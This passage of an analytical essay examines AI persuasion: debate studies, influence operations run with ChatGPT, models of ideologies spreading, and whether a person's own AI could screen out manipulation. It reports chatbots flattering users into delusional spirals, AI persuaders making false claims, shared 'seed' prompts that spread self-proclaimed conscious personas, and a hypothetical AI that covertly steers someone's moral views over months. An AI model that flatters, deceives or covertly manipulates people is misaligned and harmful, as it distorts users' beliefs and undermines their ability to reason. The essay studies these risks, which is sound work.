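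That is better than the two sides' arguments simply cancelling out, but about 30% of the final answers were still wrong. Among the sceptics, the gain over a single adviser was small and could have been due to chance. The debaters also had reliable sources to cite and took equal turns, conditions that aren't guaranteed outside an experiment.

Debates also made people more accurate in a study by Carro and colleagues, but the benefit did not clearly carry over to related questions that the AIs had not debated. People answered 58.4% of those correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. Discussing the debate in a small group did not help either. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The benefit seems to come from hearing both sides of the particular question, so Alice would need a new debate for each new question about animals.

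All these questions had known answers. If researchers ran the same experiment on how much fish matter morally, they couldn't fill in the table, because they wouldn't know who had started out right. They could measure only whether people changed their minds less often, and someone who keeps their original view may be wrong.

Outside experiments, many people also hear only one side. Smithsonian magazine described a study in which American voters talked to a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris bot, while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump bot. Each bot also strengthened the views of people who already supported its candidate. If the campaigns aim their bots at each other's supporters, the effects will partly cancel out, but if people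 mostly choose the bot that shares their views, those views will strengthen and the two camps will move further apart.

Even someone who hears both sides can't safely adopt a position halfway between them, because doing so favours the side that made more false claims. PsyPost reported on a study by Lin in which AI models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones, although both had the same instructions to stay factual.

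Even when rival persuaders cancel each other out on average, they can still change individuals' opinions a lot. Suppose each conversation moves a listener by one point, with an even chance of either direction, and the effects last. After 100 conversations, a poll of a large group would show almost no change in average opinion, but more than a third of its members would be at least ten points from where they began. Real effects fade, so the actual changes would be smaller, but a stable average is still weak evidence that persuasion is harmless.

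Agreement doesn't show that people have found the truth, either. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots could reduce polarization over the Ukraine war by 20 percentage points, and that the effect lasted for a month. *Polarization by Design* (2025) suggests that rivalry may sometimes have a similar result. It models leaders who plan how far to shift public opinion as AI makes persuasion cheaper. Adding a rival can work against polarization, partly because each leader wants to move opinion to where the other will find it hard to shift. People could therefore end up agreeing because a leader had steered them to the same position.

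A persuader can also supply the opposing side himself. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a study in which researchers in Japan recruited 480 people for conversations where one AI recommended an activity and a second AI raised objections. People tended to accept the recommendation when they saw the second AI accept it. Someone who controls both AIs can stage a debate and decide which one loses, and Alice would think she had heard the other side.

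### When honest speakers fall under suspicion

Persuaders already borrow other people's credibility. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the research centre's local staff apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who they were working for.

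These campaigns provide little evidence that AI itself made persuasion more powerful. OpenAI thought they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an earlier campaign from China against American data centres and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

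Still, the October campaigns reached further than most. OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few rise above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). During protests in Bolivia, the Russian operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to shut off La Paz's water, which the government had to deny. But a story can reach a wide audience without changing many minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

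The fake research centre also shows how one side's persuasion can hurt people who have no part in it. Its staff were sincere, so a visitor who met them and looked through their work might well have found honest researchers. Anyone who learns about the case has a reason to doubt the next small institute, even a genuine one. The midterm ads created a similar problem. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), so a careful viewer had to be suspicious of real footage too.

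Suspicion makes people harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a campaign's chatbot was there to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and wanted stronger penalties for it. This caution seems healthy, but it can also make honest speakers less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short message saying that the AI was biased against their party reduced its effect on the belief by 28%. Any competitor can therefore try to weaken an honest rival by calling it biased.

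Dai worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation altogether. Alice couldn't tell whether Bob, or the AI speaking for him, was arguing in good faith or trying to manipulate her. In Dai's picture, small groups whose members trust one another could keep thinking together but couldn't pass on what they learned to the rest of the world. Alice might still talk freely with a few people she has known for years, but if they worked out something important about animals, outsiders would have the same reason to distrust it that she has to distrust Bob.

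Time apart may not fix this. Christiano admitted that if Alice and Bob split up to think, either might decide in the meantime to treat the other as an opponent. Suppose that after ten years Bob's friends bring an argument about fish that Alice's friends have never considered. It may be exactly what they had missed, or it may be the most persuasive of ten thousand arguments that Bob's AI tested on people like them. Alice's friends can't tell which by judging whether Bob is sincere, because his AI may have convinced him first.

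## How could ideas that spread well crowd out ideas that are right?

Bob's friends might bring their argument about fish to Alice's friends without wanting to manipulate anyone. They may have found it convincing and passed it on. If people share some ideas eagerly and keep others to themselves, then after enough years most people will hold the eagerly shared ones, even if nobody planned it. Memetic capture happens when ideas take over a person's or group's thinking because they are good at spreading and persisting, whether or not they are right.

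Ideas can spread through a process like natural selection. This requires only that ideas vary, that people copy them from one another, and that people adopt or drop some ideas more often than others. Truth can affect how long people keep an idea, since they do abandon ideas that repeatedly prove unreliable. A rule that followers must recruit their neighbours and shun anyone who leaves can also help an idea gain and keep followers.

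### What holds aggressive ideologies back

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argued that religions and political ideologies already compete to spread, and that some win partly because their followers recruit the hardest and are the least likely to leave. But followers waver, and parents and preachers pass a doctrine on imperfectly. Luck and truth also affect which ideologies grow.

Even small copying errors can, over generations, remove the commands that help a doctrine spread. A sect that orders its members to recruit benefits from the order only as long as new members receive it too. If each generation passes on 90% of a doctrine's commands intact, about 35% survive after ten generations. If each generation passes on 99%, about 90% survive.

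Barnes thought persuasive AI could remove many of these limits. She imagined an AI preacher that helps followers keep their faith, and AI tutors that teach children an approved ideology with no dissenting teacher present. Some parents would probably welcome such a tutor. Barnes cited figures from 2016 suggesting that about a quarter of people in Britain, and about 40% in the United States, would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party. As followers become easier to keep and doctrines easier to copy exactly, a doctrine's success depends less on its truth.

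No one involved has to want the overall result. The company selling the tutor wants customers, and the parents want to pass their values on to their children. Barnes was wary of her own argument because she thought most past fears about declining public reasoning had been mistaken, including the fear that social media increases polarization.

### A small change in who leaves

Suppose a population is split between open-minded people and zealots. Each year 20% of the open-minded people become zealots, and 10% of the zealots become open-minded. Whatever the groups' starting sizes, the zealots settle at two thirds of the population, because at that point equal numbers switch each way (10% of two thirds equals 20% of one third).

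Suppose the zealots now have AI companions that persuade waverers to stay, so that only 1% leave each year. Their share of the population then levels off at about 95%. If they start from two thirds, they reach 86% within five years, even though their arguments are no better than before and each open-minded person is no more likely to join them in a given year.

In general, if a share *a* of the open-minded and a share *b* of the zealots switch sides each year, the zealots' share of the population approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). The last column of the table shows how long the zealots' share takes to move halfway to that limit from any starting point.

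| Open-minded who leave each year | Zealots who leave each year | Zealots' final share | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 2 |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 2 |
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 3 |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 23 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 34 |

The open-minded group could restore the old balance by reducing its own loss of members to 2%, but it would be hard to do that and stay open-minded. Members who are willing to follow a good argument will sometimes be persuaded by one to leave. If an AI companion talked them out of every doubt, they would become zealots too.

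These rates are far higher than the changes in American party loyalty that Barnes cited. If both rates were a tenth as high, at 2% and 0.1%, the zealots would still end up at about 95% of the population, but would take 33 years to get halfway there. That would give people time to notice, though the deferral period might last much longer than that. Real populations also have more than two groups, and large movements tend to split.

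The zealots in the example might be right, in which case their growth brings more people to the truth. But with the same rates they would have grown just as much if they were wrong, so a view's popularity after such a process is not evidence that it is right.

### Isolated groups or stable authoritarianism

Barnes described two extreme ways this could end. In one, people split into isolated ideological groups. They come to fear that another group's AI will manipulate them, so they keep themselves and their children to content that matches what they already believe. They welcome technology that locks beliefs in place because it seems to protect them from misinformation. Eventually the groups hardly talk to each other and can't cooperate. The last row of the table shows a mild version, in which only 1% of each side leaves each year, so the groups take 34 years to get halfway to their final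 sizes.

The other end state is stable authoritarianism, in which a government uses AI to control what its citizens believe and so becomes very hard to remove. The outcome probably depends on who controls the AI. Several suppliers with different loyalties would make isolated groups more likely, while a single supplier would give the advantage to whoever commands it.

A government might be able to crowd out rival ideas without charming companions. One reader of Barnes's essay imagined a more ordinary case, in which a censor with AI assistants does the work of hundreds and AI tools make propaganda twice as effective. The reader compared populations to territory that ideologies fight over. The ideologies with the best tools would take ground from the rest and also grow more dogmatic.

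Either outcome would defeat the purpose of the deferral period. An isolated group could keep thinking about animals, say, but would never hear outsiders' objections. In an authoritarian state, people's beliefs would depend on which views the powerful chose to promote. Barnes also expected such a society to manage its affairs badly, though capable AI might shield it from the consequences.

She also described a happier future in which state propaganda is clumsy enough for people to ridicule and AI assistants mostly avoid divisive topics. She didn't think either extreme was inevitable.

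### Asking an AI for more faith

People may also use AI to keep their own values from changing. In an exchange with Shah, Dai pointed out that many people gain status by showing loyalty to a cause, and asked why they wouldn't get AI to help.

Shah fully expected them to ask for that help, but he didn't expect most of them to lock in their values permanently. The values that earn status change over time, and he gave the example of a shift from atheism to anti-racism. Someone who had locked in the old values would do badly once new ones replaced them.

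Dai replied that most people don't think that far ahead. They would see a few members of their group use AI to lock in their values, notice how much the others admired it, and do the same to avoid falling behind. This could happen suddenly, or gradually as in past purity spirals, in which members of a movement competed to be the most devout. Shah broadly agreed with Dai's points and thought they disagreed mostly about how likely this was.

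Suppose Alice joins an animal-rights group. At first she asks her AI to remind her each morning why she joined. Later she has it hide jokes about vegans, and eventually answer her doubts as soon as she mentions them. Other members do the same and talk about it, so not doing it starts to look half-hearted. Alice can reverse any of these steps, but after each one she hears fewer reasons to reverse it.

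Shah's point about changing fashions is a good reason not to lock in a particular doctrine, but a weaker reason not to lock in loyalty, because Alice could tell her AI to keep her agreeing with whatever the group currently teaches. But people gain status only for what others can see, and others can't easily check what Alice has told her AI. A group that cared enough might ask for proof, and the most convincing proof would be an instruction she could never take back.

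Some of this commitment would be for show, but Barnes thought that the more people profess a belief, the more likely some are to take it seriously and act on it. Shah is probably right that few people would ask an AI to make them unable to change their minds. Dai's gradual version is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to ask for that.

### Telling drift from progress

Other people might lock in their values out of caution. In a world full of persuasion, Alice could reasonably ask her AI to protect her from value drift, meaning changes in her values that don't come from understanding anything better. Dai worries that Alice and her AI may be unable to tell drift from moral progress. If the AI resists every change, it will preserve any mistakes she is making now.

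Over the past year, Alice has come to believe that animals matter far more than she used to think. Should her AI protect her current values or the ones she held a year ago? It can list the film, the figures and the books that influenced her, but the list would be the same whether she learned something or was misled.

Simple tests don't settle whether people adopted a new moral view because it is right or because it spreads well. The speed of the change is a poor guide, because people sometimes recognise a wrong in an afternoon and sometimes slide into one over ten years. Someone who gives up money and friends for a new view may look sincere, but sects demand sacrifices too. A church whose young people are leaving can't tell from the departures whether they have found a better view or only a more contagious one.

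Christiano accepted that even a well-protected civilisation might have to decide which changes in its values to treat as drift, but he considered this largely separate from getting AI to do what people intend. Dai feared that people who couldn't tell drift from progress would lock in their current values to protect themselves from a volatile world.

### Belief spirals between people and chatbots

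The clearest recent evidence that AI can help keep someone believing an idea comes from belief spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. All 19 had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The study found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. One user wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions, and tried to create a church.

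In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same number of messages, also from 19 people, to estimate who was influencing whom. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then measured how much delusional messages raised the odds of another one later. A statistical model in which the chatbots influenced the users fitted the conversations much better than one in which the chatbots only echoed the users.

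A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but took 0.8 of a turn to halve, so it was the stronger of the two after about two turns. The strongest influence on average was that of each chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which took 2.5 turns to halve. New delusional messages often arrived before the effect of the old ones had faded, so the effects added up.

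This is relevant to Barnes's point about wavering followers, because a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies can keep a belief in the conversation while the user's conviction wavers.

The evidence has serious limits. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them, and their cases were severe. Mehta and colleagues couldn't run an experiment, because feeding someone's delusions would be unethical, and the order of messages alone can't prove causation. They also used an AI to label the messages, and human raters disagreed with about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

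Sharma and colleagues estimated how common such conversations are. In 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations, they found severe potential for what they call reality distortion, for example when the AI confirms a delusion. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted or acted on a distorted belief. Some conversations confirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. In most of the patterns they identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

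Careful reasoning may not protect users from a chatbot that tends to agree with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral into a false belief while talking to such a chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot tends to agree with them may make these spirals less common but probably won't prevent them all.

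Flattery doesn't always drive people to extremes, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary AI model made people's choices less polarized, even though it was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. People also found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may have less reason to build extremely flattering models than many critics assume.

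### An idea that spread from user to user

A belief spiral traps one person, while memetic capture of a community also requires the idea to spread. This seems to have happened in a case Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and reported that many users believed they had "awakened" a conscious character in their chatbot. These characters tended to share a mystical interest in spirals, and their users filled forums with long AI-written manifestos.

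Users also shared "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. About half of the seeds Lopez tried produced roughly the intended kind of character. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that in about 30% of cases users went on to a larger project, often one that helped spread the characters.

Lopez thought the AI had most likely happened to produce a pattern that kept itself going, as a biological parasite can without intending anything. The craze spread quickly from around April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o, and subsided in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew that model. An idea that depends so heavily on one product is easier to stop than a religion, although Lopez expected the characters to survive on models that anyone can download.

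Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the comparison with parasites explained anything. One argued that it was like describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Another replied that the characters that spread best would claim to be conscious whether or not they were. Both points seem right. Predicting which messages will spread requires knowing why people believe them and care about them. But a plea that appears to come from a trapped mind will move a kind person even if no such mind exists, so the plea can spread without being true.

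Lopez's evidence consists of cases gathered by hand. Heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among the people involved, so we can infer little from the craze about how easily an idea could spread this way through a more typical community.

### AI companions and whole communities

Barnes's mechanism depends more on the steady influence of AI companions than on dramatic delusions. Many people already use AI companions. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 52% of American teenagers said they regularly did.

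If a group supplied its own AI companion, members might accept it quickly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, participants' views of it had moved significantly closer to their views of their own companions. But people can feel close to a chatbot without adopting its values, and those who already have AI companions may bond with a new one unusually fast.

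Companions can also weaken a group's hold on its members. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who have AI companions, one participant quit their religion under a companion's influence. If that happened often, the zealots in the two-group example would lose more members. The effect would depend largely on whether people chose their companions freely or received them from the group.

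Most research on belief spirals still leaves out communities. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of spirals include only the user and the chatbot. In real life, friends may talk someone out of a false belief or adopt it themselves.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a whole population in which an AI learns what its users believe and repeats it back to them. The users take this as independent confirmation, grow more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI, so everyone keeps recounting the same evidence.

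In the model, one AI and *N* − 1 users each try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂, where 1 means full trust. Everyone's belief eventually approaches the truth unless (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is more than 1, in which case the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are just above 0.1.

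In larger groups, people may give less weight to the AI or to one another, so real populations could stay below this threshold. But in the model, a steady supply of fresh observations brings people back to the truth. Moral questions may offer few such observations, which would make a group's shared mistakes harder to correct.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI that summarised the group's beliefs. On all four topics tested, the group's beliefs ended up clustered near one extreme. Language models may defer to authority more readily than people do, so the simulation mainly illustrates the idea.

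Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time among those who used GPT-4 but widened among those who used GPT-3.5. The range tended to narrow faster after a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the drops were clearly more than chance. The researchers couldn't say what caused them.

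Unlike the loop Barnes described, this one favours whatever the group already leans towards, even if nobody is zealous about it. Neither loop needs anyone to plan it, and the two could combine if a group first lost its variety and then stopped losing members. None of these studies measured how often people leave a religious or political group when an AI companion encourages them to stay, the rate that made the difference between two thirds and 95%.

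## Could a person's own AI recognise and block manipulation?

A person could ask their AI to read every message first and warn them about anything meant to manipulate them. Christiano thinks this could work, because recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as writing one. When he and Dai argued about this in 2021, Christiano had a good answer for most attacks on people who are busy with something else, but he conceded that people trying to answer a hard question together are an important exception.

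### Screening what reaches Alice

Dai asked how people could avoid harmful messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Christiano replied that he would ignore messages from strangers, and that attackers usually couldn't force words in front of him, just as they usually can't shoot him today. Automated systems would read most messages first and tell him what effect each was meant to have. Senders might also have to pay deposits or accept legal liability, so even a failed attack would cost them something.

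He expected some people to take less care than others. Those who were easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future for a time, and might regain some of it later through governments that still cared about their welfare. That is a serious drawback in a plan meant to give people time to make up their minds.

Christiano compared the problem to computer security. He thought it might prove too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it didn't seem to him especially hard in principle.

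### The parity claim

His optimism depends on parity, meaning that the defending AI is as capable and well informed as the attacking AI. Suppose Bob's AI drafts a thousand messages, predicts how likely each one is to win Alice's support in the land dispute, and sends the best. If Alice's AI is equally capable, it can read that message and make the same prediction. If the message would work for a reason Alice would reject, such as a groundless fear of losing a friend, her AI can block it or add a warning.

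The right response depends on the attack. If a message would lead Alice to a false conclusion, her AI should explain the error. If it threatens her, her AI should help her stick to whatever policy she has chosen for dealing with threats.

Existing technology gives the claim some support. Alice's AI could screen her incoming mail with the kind of model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick the most persuasive replies. But the model would measure only how persuasive a message is, and sound arguments persuade people too. To separate good reasons from bad ones, her AI would need the kind of judgement that most models in the *TASTE* experiment showed little sign of. AI may therefore learn to predict which messages will persuade Alice well before it can judge the reasons they give.

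Even if the two AIs are equally skilled, Bob's can spend a month on one message, while Alice's has to check everything she receives. Christiano acknowledged that a defender must guard against every kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one to work. But he thought defenders also had advantages, such as being able to penalise a sender after discovering an attack. An AI that has worked with Alice for years may also predict her reactions better than a stranger's AI can.

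### Why a predictable push should fail

Christiano used a simple case to show what parity would achieve. Let *X* be the verdict Alice would reach after ideal reflection on some question, such as whether animals matter a great deal. Nobody can carry out that reflection, so she reaches a verdict *X′* by ordinary reading and talking. Her AI treats *X′* as evidence about *X* and acts on *X″*, its best guess at *X*.

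Now the animal-rights group sends Alice its slaughterhouse film, hoping to change *X′* and, through it, *X″*. If her AI has all the information the group has, including that the group chose this film, the group can't push *X″* in a direction it can predict, because the AI could foresee the same push and would correct for it. If the film tends to move Alice's own verdict one way, her AI will give that verdict less weight.

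Suppose the AI starts at even odds, and Alice normally reaches the ideal verdict 80% of the time, whichever verdict that is. If she concludes that animals matter a great deal, her AI should be 80% confident that they do. But if, after watching the film, she would reach this conclusion 90% of the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, her AI should be only 56% confident.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* sets out the underlying rule that a rational agent can't expect new information to move her own belief in a particular direction. If she expects to be more convinced tomorrow, she should already be more convinced today. But a sender who knows something that Alice's AI doesn't can often predict which way the AI's belief will move, so Christiano's argument holds only if the AI knows what the attacker knows.

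The rule also fixes only the average belief, and a sender may care more about a decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor's investigation revealed everything, she would convict 30% of defendants. Instead, he designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so she convicts them all, or 60% of defendants. She knows how he designed the investigation, and her average belief in guilt is still 30%.

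Alice's AI would be open to the same trick if it acted as soon as *X″* passed 50%. A higher threshold would help. If the judge required 90% confidence, even the best-designed investigation could get her to convict only a third of defendants.

A more serious limitation is that Christiano's argument protects the AI's actions but not Alice's beliefs, which the sender can still change at will. The film may convince her completely while her AI's estimate stays at 56%. If the AI acts on its own estimate, it overrules her, but if it defers to her, the manipulation succeeds. Christiano noted that deferring to someone is quite different from treating her judgement as evidence, and that nobody has defined the ideal reflection that is supposed to determine *X*.

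### What a hand-picked argument is worth

To form its estimate, Alice's AI has to consider how the sender chose his message. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at first. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If he chose those three tosses in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If he reported every head he saw, the other seven tosses were tails, and the chance is about 6%.

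Arguments can work the same way. Suppose that whenever someone looks for an argument about a moral view, they find a persuasive one in favour 60% of the time if the view is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. Otherwise, they find an argument against it. If they start from even odds, finding one argument in favour justifies 60% confidence in the view.

Now suppose the sender looks at five arguments and sends one in favour if he finds any. He will find at least one 99% of the time if the view is right, and 92% of the time if it is wrong. An argument from him therefore justifies only about 52% confidence that the view is right.

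The table shows what a reader should believe if she knows how many arguments the sender looked at for each one he sent. A naive reader, who treats every argument as the first one the sender found, reaches 60% after one message and 88% after five, no matter how many the sender looked at.

| Arguments examined per message | Justified belief after one message | Justified belief after five messages |
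|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 2 | 57% | 80% |
| 5 | 52% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% |

The informed reader only needs to know how hard the sender searched, and doesn't have to find a mistake in any of the messages. But the sender has a strong incentive to hide how hard he searched.

The best-of-five case also illustrates the rule about averages. The informed reader's belief rises slightly in about 96% of cases. In the other 4%, the sender finds nothing to send, and his silence should lower her belief to 12%, so the average stays at 50%. But she can learn from his silence only if she knows he was looking for something to send. If she acted whenever her belief rose above 50%, she would do what he wanted about 96% of the time.

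Knowing that senders pick their messages can also make people reject good ones. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who chooses one of several policies to put to someone who often can't assess it. A policy chosen at random would, on average, benefit them both. In their main example, the proposer has eight policies, and the other party can assess the chosen one only a quarter of the time. About 84% of the proposals would benefit both sides, but the other party accepts only 34%.

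Her caution is reasonable, because if she trusted him more, he would take advantage of her more often. In the same example, if he let chance pick the policy, his average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and hers from 0.10 to 1.03. Ali and colleagues also find that both can gain when she can assess proposals more often, mainly because more good ones get through. A better defender AI might do the same for honest people who write to Alice.

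Alice could also dismiss every argument she dislikes on the grounds that her opponent selected it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against this. If she already knows her own side's best arguments, her opponent's selectiveness gives her no reason to think her side has others she hasn't heard.

### A conversation steered over months

Dai then described a hypothetical attack that would be harder to screen, in which he tells his AI to talk to Christiano in his name until Christiano believes some moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI avoids anything that Christiano's defences might flag, and each message looks like part of a normal conversation about ethics. Dai asked how an automated system could tell this apart from a real discussion, and what it might say to warn Christiano.

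Pointing out errors may not help. Any false claims in the messages would be philosophical, and Dai thought that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect them without knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

Christiano realised that they had been discussing different situations. He had been thinking of people under attack while going about their ordinary business, and he expected them to postpone most moral debate until it was safer. In the meantime, they could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good.

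But he also tried to answer the attack directly. Suppose the attacker considers a few things a person might naturally say, and always sends the one that most favours his conclusion. Even if a natural conversation would have ended somewhere sensible, these small choices could add up to a serious mistake. With parity, the defender can tell that each message favours the attacker's conclusion. It won't know at first whether this is chance or manipulation, but after a few messages it should notice that the errors consistently favour that conclusion.

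This works well against a greedy attacker. Using the earlier numbers, suppose Alice's AI initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a correspondent is sending the best of five arguments every time. It should raise that chance to 67% after five arguments in a row for the same view, and to 96% after ten.

A more patient attacker is much harder to catch. Suppose his view is wrong, and for two in every five messages he picks whichever of five candidates best supports it. He sends the rest without selecting. About 61 of every 100 messages will then favour his view, compared with about 60 from an honest friend if the view were right. Telling the two apart by counting would take thousands of messages.

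After 100 such messages, the AI's belief depends almost entirely on how suspicious it was at the start. If it thought there was a 10% chance of this kind of steering, it ends up about 90% confident in a false view. If it thought the chance was 50%, its confidence stays at about 50%, and it would also have stayed there if an honest friend had been telling Alice something true.

Christiano conceded that although a defending AI as capable as the attacker's can tell which of two messages does more to favour a conclusion, it can't see the messages the attacker chose not to send. It may therefore be unable to tell whether he is steering the conversation or whether sound reasoning leads that way. If the attacker looked at five arguments and only one supported the conclusion, someone who had seen all five would give the conclusion a probability of 23%. The defending AI sees only the supporting argument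 and arrives at 52%, even if it knows he looked at five. The attacker can predict this error because he has seen the other four.

Christiano thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but Alice and her AI don't, or when she wants her AI to defer to a discussion that includes other people. Otherwise, her AI could come up with the missing alternatives itself. For example, if Bob sends her ten studies about pain in fish, her AI can find the ten he left out.

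That exception probably covers a lot of moral reflection, since Christiano wanted people to keep talking partly so that they could learn from each other. A hen farmer, a slaughterhouse worker and someone raised never to harm an animal could each tell Alice things that nobody has written down. Their testimony may be what she most needs to hear, but her AI has little to check it against.

More capable AI could narrow the exception by working out what such people would say. But if Alice wants her AI to defer to human discussion because she doesn't trust its moral judgement, she still has to rely on what other people choose to tell her.

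### Predicting what an honest friend would say

Before Christiano gave that answer, Dai had tried to imagine a filter that might catch a steered conversation. Alice's AI would keep a model of what her friend Carol would say if nobody had manipulated her, and flag messages that didn't fit. Since people change their minds, the AI would also have to predict how Carol's views would develop through her own thinking and through talking to other people who hadn't been manipulated.

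Suppose Carol spends a month thinking about insects and reaches a conclusion that surprises her. When she drafts a message telling Alice, Carol's AI warns that it will look suspicious and make Alice's AI more likely to block her in future. She might well decide not to send it. If many people made the same choice, Dai argued, moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people actually thought.

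Even a fairly accurate filter would mostly flag sincere people. Suppose a rival's AI has manipulated one in every hundred people who write to Alice with a surprising new view. If the filter flags 90% of these people and only 5% of the others, about 85% of the people it flags will be sincere. These sincere people will include those whose views have changed the most, such as a farmer who has come to think her own trade is wrong.

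Poor filters could also be hard to fix. People would have to work together to improve them, but no one could be sure whether a colleague was trying to build a better filter or to weaken everyone's defences. Dai feared that this could make an early failure permanent.

Christiano said he would rather look at the effects of a message than judge whether its sender was malicious or manipulated. If Carol's argument is bad, Alice's AI can explain what is wrong with it, and Carol remains free to surprise people. But he agreed that his approach would look a lot like the filter when facing Dai's slow attack. When an AI can't find a flaw in an argument, it has to judge by whether the conversation is drifting in a suspicious direction.

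Dai's preferred solution is to give AI a sound theory of metaphilosophy, so that it can correct mistakes in moral reasoning whoever makes them. One critic doubted that people would agree on such a theory, because many would reject any that ruled out beliefs they already held. Dai hoped that a good theory might still be widely accepted, as standards of reasoning in maths and science have been. But he thought it quite possible that the critic was right, or that there was no good theory to find. He discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse.

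### Asking for the other side

Shah was more hopeful in a separate exchange with Dai. He expected that AI could mostly tell when someone had optimised a piece of philosophy to persuade, or could at least give persuasive counterarguments. If Alice's AI suspects that a rival has manipulated Carol, it should say so, make sure Alice understands the possible consequences, and let her decide what to do.

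Dai thought this would lead careful people to throw suspicious messages away and lose touch with everyone else's moral thinking, while less careful people would read them and fall under someone's influence. He asked how anyone could train an AI to distinguish philosophy optimised for persuasion from honest philosophy that happens to be very persuasive.

Shah's answer avoids the need for that distinction. Alice's AI only has to know that there are persuasive arguments on the other side and that Carol's letter leaves them out. It can then tell her that the letter looks one-sided. It could also tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one. Shah admitted that Alice would be in trouble if her AI knew of no counterarguments and found the letter convincing too, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

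Dai replied that this warning would almost always be true, so the AI would attach it to sound letters as well as misleading ones. People can also fall for bad counterarguments, and a capable AI will nearly always know of something that would persuade Alice of the opposite. Reading the counterarguments would not be safe either, because her AI might have chosen them for their power to persuade. Her friends might even stop sending her arguments, for fear that her AI would respond by convincing her of the opposite.

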